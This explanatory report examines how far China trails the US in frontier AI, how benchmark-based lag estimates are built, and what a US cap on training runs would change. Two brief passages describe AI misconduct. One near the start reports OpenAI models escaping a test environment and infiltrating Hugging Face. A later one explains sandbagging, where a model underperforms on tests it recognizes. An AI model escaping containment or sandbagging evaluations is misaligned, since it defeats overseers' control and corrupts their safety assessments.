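# The US lead in AI and how a US restriction on large training runs would change it

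## The question and the terms needed to answer it

American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are the nearest followers, by most estimates some months behind. They all train their models by running very large computations on specialized chips, and the strongest current models (frontier models) have generally needed the largest computations. A government that wants to slow the arrival of more powerful AI can therefore try to limit these computations. It can set a cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train a single model, or order a pause, a temporary stop on training above such a cap.

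Calls to slow AI development reached Congress in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models broke out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then quit the industry in protest, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, in The Straits Times, reported that members of Congress had many proposals but agreed on little. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause the development of advanced systems, while other members favor safety reviews or a requirement to report catastrophic risks.

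A US law restricting large training runs would bind developers in the United States but not those in China. The question is therefore how long the US would stay ahead if it alone stopped or capped its largest training runs, and when other countries would build dangerous systems. A system counts as dangerous here if it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, or if it could escape human control.

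The US could stay ahead in AI without staying safe, or the reverse. If the restriction came early, China could catch up while every model in the world was still fairly harmless. The US could also keep its lead and still face dangerous models abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from a career-advice nonprofit, illustrates this with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised national security concerns in 2026. The episode argues that people should expect whatever worries them about the best American AI today to appear in Chinese AI about six months later.

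### Why the length of the lead matters for policy

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to agree on a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. Both are on the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. International agreements take time, so it may be easiest to start with a pause in the US. If the US lead is large enough, a domestic pause may be sufficient in the short term, and the US can use the months its lead provides to negotiate and to work out how each side would check the other's compliance. If the lead is small or absent, China has to pause at the same time.

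Barnett and Scher also think that halting first might make an agreement more likely, because a country that gives up something valuable shows that it takes the danger seriously. But they do not think a domestic halt would be stable for long, because other nations would eventually advance on their own. They leave other sequences open, such as the US pressing other countries to halt before it does.

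Their argument depends on whether the lead would survive a pause for longer than diplomacy and verification would take, but they give no figure for either duration. For example, a lead that lasted eight months would be long enough if an agreement took six months, but far too short if it took three years. IANS reported in *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* that the US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents. That provides some of the diplomatic groundwork, but it is still far from a treaty with inspections.

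Amodei (2026) also treats the lead as a limited margin that can be used up, but he wants to use it to slow progress and rejects a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risk prevention can keep up. He adds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, above all China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead.

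House Speaker Mike Johnson, the Republican who largely controls which bills reach the House floor, draws a different conclusion from the same rivalry. On September 13, 2026, he told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." In Phifer's (2026) *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, he accepts that AI needs some guardrails and says he would recall the House "if we had a solution." He opposes an emergency moratorium, arguing that the companies disagree about what the rules should be, know more about the technology than Congress does, and can halt their own work whenever they like. Earlier in the year, he had asked for a single national framework with safeguards, according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*.

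The strongest version of Johnson's case includes an estimate by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser. In a remark that 80,000 Hours quotes, Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts." If he is right, even a short pause would use up much of the lead. A hastily written statute might also outlast the emergency that produced it. And if frontier models confer a military advantage, the US might not be able to win back a position it had given away.

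Part of this disagreement is about which outcomes would be harmful, rather than about forecasts. Barnett and Scher expect that nobody could control a system far smarter than people, so they think the US building one first would be about as bad as China doing so. Johnson thinks the harm would come from China having better models than the US. If both sides accepted that China would catch up within a year of an American pause, Johnson would have a reason to reject the pause, while Barnett and Scher would have a deadline for bringing China into it.

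The simplest estimate of how long the US lead would last under a restriction assumes that American progress stops completely and Chinese progress continues at its old speed. A six-month lead, for example, would then last about six months. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, disputes the assumption about China. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and methods, so a slower US would leave them less to learn from. The article concludes that limits on American developers would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. That conclusion depends heavily on how much China gains by following the US, and there is little evidence on this.

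A better estimate might not settle the political debate. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the US would need before it could slow down. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody had a clear answer, and that the proposed policies implied a larger lead is always better. These were conversations on one trip, not a survey, but they point to a difficulty for anyone who proposes to widen the lead first and restrict training later.

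### Training runs, compute and better methods

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Before training, these numbers are more or less random. In pre-training, software shows the model huge amounts of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the parameters a little each time to reduce the error. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and scored tasks, such as programming problems, to make it better at following instructions and finishing work. A training run is any computation that produces or substantially improves a model, so the term covers both stages.

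This breadth matters more than it used to. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, which is the traditional view. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimates that pre-training took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and projects that it will take 7% in late 2026, while post-training rises from about 5% to 55%. If these outside estimates are even roughly correct, a cap that counted only pre-training would miss most of the training that these companies do.

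Anthropic has provided a small example of a pause. UA.News reports that the company postponed the start of pre-training for its next top model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen its safeguards first. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the delay.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. For pre-training, a common rule of thumb is

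C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Take a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. The rule gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice, the run takes about 43 days. With half as many chips it would take twice as long and still come to the same number of FLOP. A cap expressed in FLOP therefore limits the total amount of calculation, whatever the number of chips or days.

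("Compute" can be a confusing word, because people use it both for the chips and for the operations that the chips perform. "Training compute" always refers to the operations.)

More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, but with diminishing returns. As ChinaTalk points out, each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute. Suppose one step takes ten times as much. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is then one step, and so is going from 10^26 to 10^27, although the second increase takes ten times as many additional operations. A developer that lost half of its training compute would fall back by only about 0.3 of a step, because the base-ten logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. This is one reason to think that a moderate restriction might reduce the US lead by less than the size of the cut suggests.

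Capability also rises when developers find better methods, such as a more effective model design, cleaner data, or a training procedure that wastes fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a given capability needs. If better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 in a little over two years.

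Better methods could let American developers keep improving their models under a fixed cap, and could let developers abroad reach a dangerous level with fewer chips than the pioneers needed. Barnett and Scher regard control over chips as a key lever for governments, but warn that algorithmic progress could weaken it for this reason.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model's developer decides who may have its weights. If the model is closed, customers send requests to the company's computers and receive answers, and the company can refuse service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and modify them. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the technology policy scholar R. David Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The recipe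 comparison is a little generous because, as Edelman notes, many models that their makers call open come without the training data or a full account of how the developer made them.

The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, whereas most Chinese developers release theirs. Price is a large part of the Chinese models' appeal. Edelman says that some American companies are uncomfortable with Chinese open models but use them anyway because they cost about 5% as much as the American alternatives.

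Open weights limit what a restriction on training can achieve, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied, and a developer in any country can continue training from it. If a Chinese company published the weights of a dangerous model, people in many other countries would have that model almost as soon as people in China did. A competitor can also learn from a closed model by training its own model on the closed model's answers, which is called distillation.

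### Leading in models, in computing power and in use

President Trump has said of AI, "We are leading China by a lot." A lead in AI can mean three different things, and people who talk about the AI race often switch between them.

A lead in models means that one country's best model can do things that the other's cannot yet do, and is naturally expressed as a length of time. A lead in computing power means having more or better AI chips, and is usually measured as a ratio. A lead in putting AI to use means that a country's companies, public services and armed forces use the technology more widely, regardless of who invented it.

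Several China specialists think that how widely a country uses AI matters most. On the Brookings podcast, Kyle Chan says that American companies focus on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), while Chinese policy aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Edelman argues that power comes more from this spread through the economy than from ranking first on benchmarks. It is not obvious which country is ahead in use. China appears stronger in robots and other physical applications, but 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

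These may be sound reasons to worry less about the frontier, but the effect of a US restriction depends first on the lead in models. The restriction would limit training, and it would not prevent American hospitals or factories from adopting existing models. The dangers at issue also depend on what a model can do, and a country could use AI throughout its factories without having a model capable of a serious cyberattack.

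Computing power matters here because it is a cause of the US lead in models. Anthropic, which argues for keeping American chips from China, calls compute the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. Chan likewise says that US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, have made it harder for Chinese developers to train at American scale. But capability is far from proportional to computing power. 80,000 Hours gives the US a roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power but a lead in models of only about half a year.

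Other resources affect the lead in models only to the extent that developers can use them for training. Qian argues that the scarce input is advanced chips and memory, where China remains far behind. Commentators often cite China's electricity generation, about twice that of the US, as a sign that it will win, but Qian says that industry consumes almost two-thirds of that electricity. Cheap power helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it cannot replace the chips they are unable to buy or make.

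## How a difference in capability is expressed in months

Sacks's estimate of six to nine months and the half-year in the 80,000 Hours episode both express a difference in capability as a length of time. No test measures that time directly, so analysts infer it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An analyst estimates when models from the two countries reached the same score, and the analyst's choices can make the result several times larger or smaller. After the Chinese company Moonshot announced a model called Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a race that had reset overnight, while other estimates based on the same model ranged from about one month to almost a year.

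### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. People who quote a lead in months usually mean the backward-looking gap, because it needs only past data, whereas the forward-looking gap is a forecast.

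On a graph with time along the bottom and capability up the side, the upper line shows the best American model at each date and the lower line shows the best Chinese model. The gap in months is the horizontal distance between the lines, measured from today's point on either one. Suppose the American line is at 160 points today and rises 15 points a year, while the Chinese line is at 152.5 and rises 10 points a year. The backward-looking gap is the distance from today's point on the Chinese line back to the American line. It is six months, because the US was at 152.5 half a year ago. The forward-looking gap is the distance from today's point on the American line forward to the Chinese line. It is nine months, because China needs that long to gain the missing 7.5 points.

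In general, if the lines are straight,

backward-looking gap = difference in points ÷ leader's speed

forward-looking gap = difference in points ÷ follower's speed

The two gaps are equal only when both countries progress at the same speed. If China gained 20 points a year in this example, the backward-looking gap would still be six months, but the forward-looking gap would fall to four and a half months.

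If the US paused completely, its AI capability would stop rising, so the forward-looking gap is the better guide to how long the lead would last if Chinese progress continued at its previous pace.

### Single models or trend lines

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the best American score rises in steps, and a Chinese model's score will rarely match one of those steps exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a Substack post by an independent blogger, describes two ways to deal with this.

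One way to express the gap in months is to find the American record-holders that score just below and just above the Chinese model. The times since their releases are the upper and lower limits of the gap. This method uses real models and real dates, but the result depends on when companies launched their products, and a small error in one score can place the Chinese model between a different pair of American models. The method also cannot show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

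The alternative is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this because it uses more data and shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But the result depends on the type of line, and a fitted line smooths over sudden breaks. If K3 marked the start of faster Chinese progress, the older models in the trend would hide it. scaling01 accepts that this could put K3 at a disadvantage, but finds only one or two such breaks in about five years, none caused by an increase in model size.

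The research organization Epoch AI uses a version of the first method. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and counts the time since the leading American model last scored at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The measured gap can jump. It grew to 14 months before shrinking because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until May 2024.

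### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while. On a hard one, early models all score near zero and later models all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale that can cover several years of models. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks and notes that Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models itself, funded the paper behind the method.

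The ECI uses item response theory, a technique that education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. For example, Epoch gives two benchmarks the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. To move from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on the first benchmark but only about 13 on the second.

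A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3. Because both models took test 2, the program can compare them and also estimate whether test 3 is harder than test 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, even though the calculation uses no information about release dates or training compute.

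The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch.

Dividing a difference in points by 14 can give a misleading estimate of the lag in years. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that capability rises in steps. A new model can put the leader far ahead in a day, even though the leader was at the follower's level only a few months earlier.

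*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that equal rises in the ECI need not be equal gains in capability. It compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The spacing of the ECI scale comes from its statistical model. A bracket needs only the correct order of the models, so stretching or squeezing the scale would leave its dates unchanged. But trend lines and forecasts depend on the spacing, so the objection applies more to forward-looking gaps than to backward-looking ones.

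A single number also hides differences between skills, since a country could be months behind in one area and nearly level in another. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with separate scores for areas such as scientific knowledge and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps).

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler and very popular index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. The company chooses the weights, and a percentage point on an easy test counts as much as one on a hard test with the same weight. scaling01 calculates that agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the total, and considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general capability.

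### The Kimi K3 calculation

K3 had no official ECI when scaling01 wrote about it, a day or so after its release. scaling01 first estimated a score of 158.3 from the Artificial Analysis index, which correlates closely with the ECI. A direct calculation from early Epoch and Moonshot benchmark results then gave a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

That put K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The first came out on February 5, 2026, 161 days before K3, and the second on March 5, 133 days before K3. K3 was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The gap between the fitted American and Chinese trend lines was slightly larger, at 6.1 months.

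To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected users on April 7, 2026. Epoch had no score for it, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and got 161, with an interval from 158 to 166. This conversion weakens the calculation because Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and hugobowne warns in *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organization, that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. If 161 is right, the Chinese trend line reaches it on March 7, 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview appeared.

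| scaling01's measure | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking, bracket | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward-looking, trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Forward-looking, to Claude Mythos Preview | not calculated | 11 months (8.7 to 14.4) |

The 11 months are counted from the release of Mythos Preview. More than three of them had passed when K3 came out, leaving a little under eight. The shorter figure is the relevant one for how long China still needed as of July. Mythos Preview also seems to have been unusually strong for its date, since its estimated score is above that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months later. That lengthens the forward-looking gap, regardless of how fast the two countries are progressing.

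The forecast also depends on which trend it extends. When scaling01 extended the trends of two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, both projected trends reached 161 in late December 2026, less than nine months after Mythos Preview. This may be a better forecast, since a country needs only one company to catch up. But choosing the fastest companies after the fact favors companies that have been lucky.

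Epoch AI's own score for K3, in its data of September 1, 2026, is 157.3, almost two points above scaling01's preliminary figure. K3 still falls between the same two OpenAI models. On Epoch's trend line for American models, the new score corresponds to early February 2026, a gap of about five months.

The gap is more uncertain than the width of the bracket suggests. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, K3 would fall between American models from November and December 2025, about seven to eight months before K3. At the top, it would fall between models from March and April 2026, about three to four months before K3. These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the American scores. The backward-looking gap on this index is about five months, and probably between three and eight.

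The gap on the Artificial Analysis index is much smaller, apparently because it is counted from the releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Its range matches the 49 and 37 days since those releases. K3 scored 57 on the index, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) calls comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out in April, and counting from its release would give a gap of almost three months, so even this index does not clearly support a gap of only six weeks.

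The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining difference between indexes. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first among all tested models at building the visible parts of websites. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%. K3 will therefore look almost level with the American models on an index weighted toward programming, and further behind on one that gives difficult mathematics more weight. The forecasts differ too, with China overtaking the US in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis trend lines and never overtaking it on the ECI trend lines.

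The ECI is the better of the two for a restriction meant to delay dangerous systems because it covers more kinds of ability, though neither measures danger directly.

### Why Stanford's 2.7% is not a length of time

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report concluded that the performance gap between the US and China had "effectively closed." According to Business Today, the report's evidence included a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's top model over the best Chinese model in March 2026. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

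Arena's scores work like Elo ratings in chess. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

probability that voters prefer the higher-rated model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

With a difference of 39 points, voters would choose the American model over the Chinese one in about 56% of comparisons, excluding ties.

The 2.7% comes from dividing 39 by 1,464, but a rating of zero does not mean zero ability. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage would fall to 1.6%, even though nothing about the models or the votes had changed.

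Converting the 39 points into months requires knowing when the best American model last had a rating of about 1,464. If the top American rating had been rising by 10 points a month, the gap would be about four months. At 20 points a month, it would be about two. A lead that seems negligible as a percentage could therefore be roughly the same lead that other analysts describe as several months.

The Stanford report also said that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025," but Epoch finds that every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Both can be true because Arena records which answers people prefer, and models of quite different ability answer many everyday questions equally well.

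### Biases in the measured gap

Developers can train a model specifically for well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models could be larger than it looks. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, this would make the US lead look shorter than it is. Distillation from American models may have a similar effect. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi expects K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice and guesses that it is about six months behind.

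Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, shows how large the effect of benchmark tuning could be. According to scaling01, it came close to Opus 4.8 on many coding benchmarks that Z.ai reported, which would put it less than three weeks behind that model. In simulated cyberattacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. Benchmark tuning could explain the difference between these results, but GLM-5.2 may also simply be better at ordinary programming than at hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, later found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on a test of exploiting software flaws.

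Rankings also leave out models that the public cannot use. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) notes that the July comparisons excluded Mythos. This omission affects the forward-looking gap but not the bracket for K3, because the bracket depends only on when the US passed K3's level, and Mythos was far above it. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its release. Counting from that date would lengthen scaling01's estimate of the forward-looking gap from 11 months to more than 12, though the February version may not have been the same model.

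Safety testing causes a related error. If an American company spends three months testing a finished model and a Chinese company spends one, the American lead measured from release dates is two months too short. An equal delay in both countries cancels out in the backward-looking gap. scaling01 thinks the true lead could be about a month longer than release dates suggest because American testing is more thorough, but this is a guess, and Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

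Most capability scores don't reflect how much money and time a model needs. thezvi notes that K3's published scores come from its maximum-effort setting, at which it typically produces far more text than the American models do in similar tests. Price is weaker evidence that the scores hide a gap in efficiency. Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3 at $0.94 per task on its index, slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and about half as much as Opus 4.8. But on a separate test of office work, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Prices can also differ from the developer's real costs. Efficiency matters most when a country wants to run many copies of a model at once, since a less efficient model needs more chips for the same work.

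Finally, a model may perform below its real ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train the model to underperform on dangerous tasks, or the model might recognize the test and underperform without anyone intending it. scaling01 suggests that American developers suppress abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and they also put safety filters around their models. Ordinary tests would then understate the American lead in the areas that matter most for safety. But sandbagging by a Chinese model would make the lead look too long, and scaling01 does not estimate either effect.

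Most of these biases make the measured US lead too short, but adding a few months for each one would be a mistake. Several overlap. For example, a model that its developer keeps back for safety testing is also an unreleased model. The only correction to K3's score so far also shortened the measured lead, because Epoch's fuller data raised the score by almost two points.

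## How far China and other states are behind

The five-month lag calculated for K3 is toward the lower end of published estimates, most of which put China's best models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ in large part because analysts use different tests.

### Published estimates of China's lag

In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. Two months later, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading US models.

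CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading US models. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each of the five fields equal weight. It combined the results with a simpler form of the method behind the ECI. The simpler form lets tasks differ in difficulty but assumes that success rises equally steeply with ability on every task.

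Eight months can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, which makes its odds about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The model was about two months behind on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks and eight months behind on CAISI's. DeepSeek and CAISI, a US government agency, may each have reasons to prefer one answer, but CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results and included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

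CAISI later found a shorter lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall capability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025. Z.ai had reported strong coding results, but GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software benchmark.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

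AISI and Epoch AI both compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than China with the US. The two comparisons usually give similar results because, in 2026, the strongest open-weight models have been Chinese and the strongest closed models American. But if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, the lag of open-weight models would be longer than China's.

The most recent estimates are a little higher than those from the summer. Dan Wang, who writes about China's technology and industry, put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay that the Hoover Institution published in November 2026. He does not explain the range. Later that month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported for Tom's Hardware that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months." That headline describes a possible future lag.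 Ahmed also cites two shorter estimates of the current lag, six to seven months from Epoch AI and three to six months from Mozilla. Nine months is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a measurement.

| Date | Source and measure | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI, average over the period | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
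| May 2026 | CAISI, nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, benchmarks in four fields | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, cyber tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with older closed models | 4 to 7 months |
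| July 2026 | scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 with GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| November 2026 | Wang, own judgment | Leading US and Chinese companies | 6 to 9 months |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, as cited by Ahmed | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months, and CAISI estimates eight. Both estimates cover almost the same part of 2026, so timing does not explain the difference. CAISI tested one Chinese model and relied more on private tests, whereas Epoch AI averaged over several months, using the best open-weight model at each point. Together, the estimates suggest a lag of about half a year. A lag of two months or less is hard to defend without relying on benchmarks the developers chose.

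### Chinese models released since August 2026

Three newer releases, which all did well when they came out, could have changed this picture: Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, makes the strongest case that China is catching up. Its analyst Robert Lea compared the best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that he found the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after the release of V4.1 Flash.

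Neither the 3% nor Stanford's 2.7% measures how long China would take to catch up. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. V4.1 Flash was further behind on a widely cited intelligence index, where it scored 39.5 in an October ranking, according to International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?*. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, scored 43.4.

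The Artificial Analysis index gives a longer series, but its scores from different dates are not comparable because the company keeps replacing the tests. The June scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The August scores come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, and the September scores come from The Code, which reposted the company's announcement.

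*중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reported on October 26 that K3.1 Pro had come within three points of the best American model. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, on which the gap was 12 points. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, while Ahmed gives K3.1 Pro 47.

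| Date (2026) | Index version | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 | 16 |
| August | Before 4.3 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 60 | 3 |
| September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 44 | 9 |
| October 26 | Last before 5 | 3 points ahead of K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
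| October 27 | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

Some of these changes came from new models and others from new tests. Opus 5's lead over K3 grew from three points in August to seven in September, although neither model had changed. The October jump from three points to 12 happened overnight. Both times the tests changed, the Chinese models' scores fell more than the American models' scores.

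One possible reason is that Chinese developers had tuned their models for the old tests. In version 5, evaluations with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the index. But K3 had already come second in July on a private test, AA-Briefcase, in which models work through thousands of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents. Artificial Analysis rated it 1,543, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501.

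Version 5 also changed the mix of skills tested by adding FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code changes by whether the software's maintainers would accept them, and a set of scientific research tasks done on a computer. If Chinese models are weaker at these, the new index would show a larger gap even without any tuning. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published totals don't show how much each contributes.

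Fable 5.2 is also expensive to run, at $26.54 per task on the index. It wrote 275 million tokens to complete the evaluation, almost four times the median, so some of its lead may come from using more computation on each answer.

### Where China is closest and furthest behind

The eight-month figure for V4 Pro combines fields in which it was almost level with GPT-5.5 and fields in which it was far behind. CAISI's results for both models show how much the choice of task matters:

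| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024, a school competition | 96% | 96% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice questions | 96% | 90% |
| Software, public test | SWE-Bench Verified, repairing existing programs | 81% | 74% |
| Software, private test | PortBench, rewriting tools in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, mostly unpublished puzzles | 79% | 46% |
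| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

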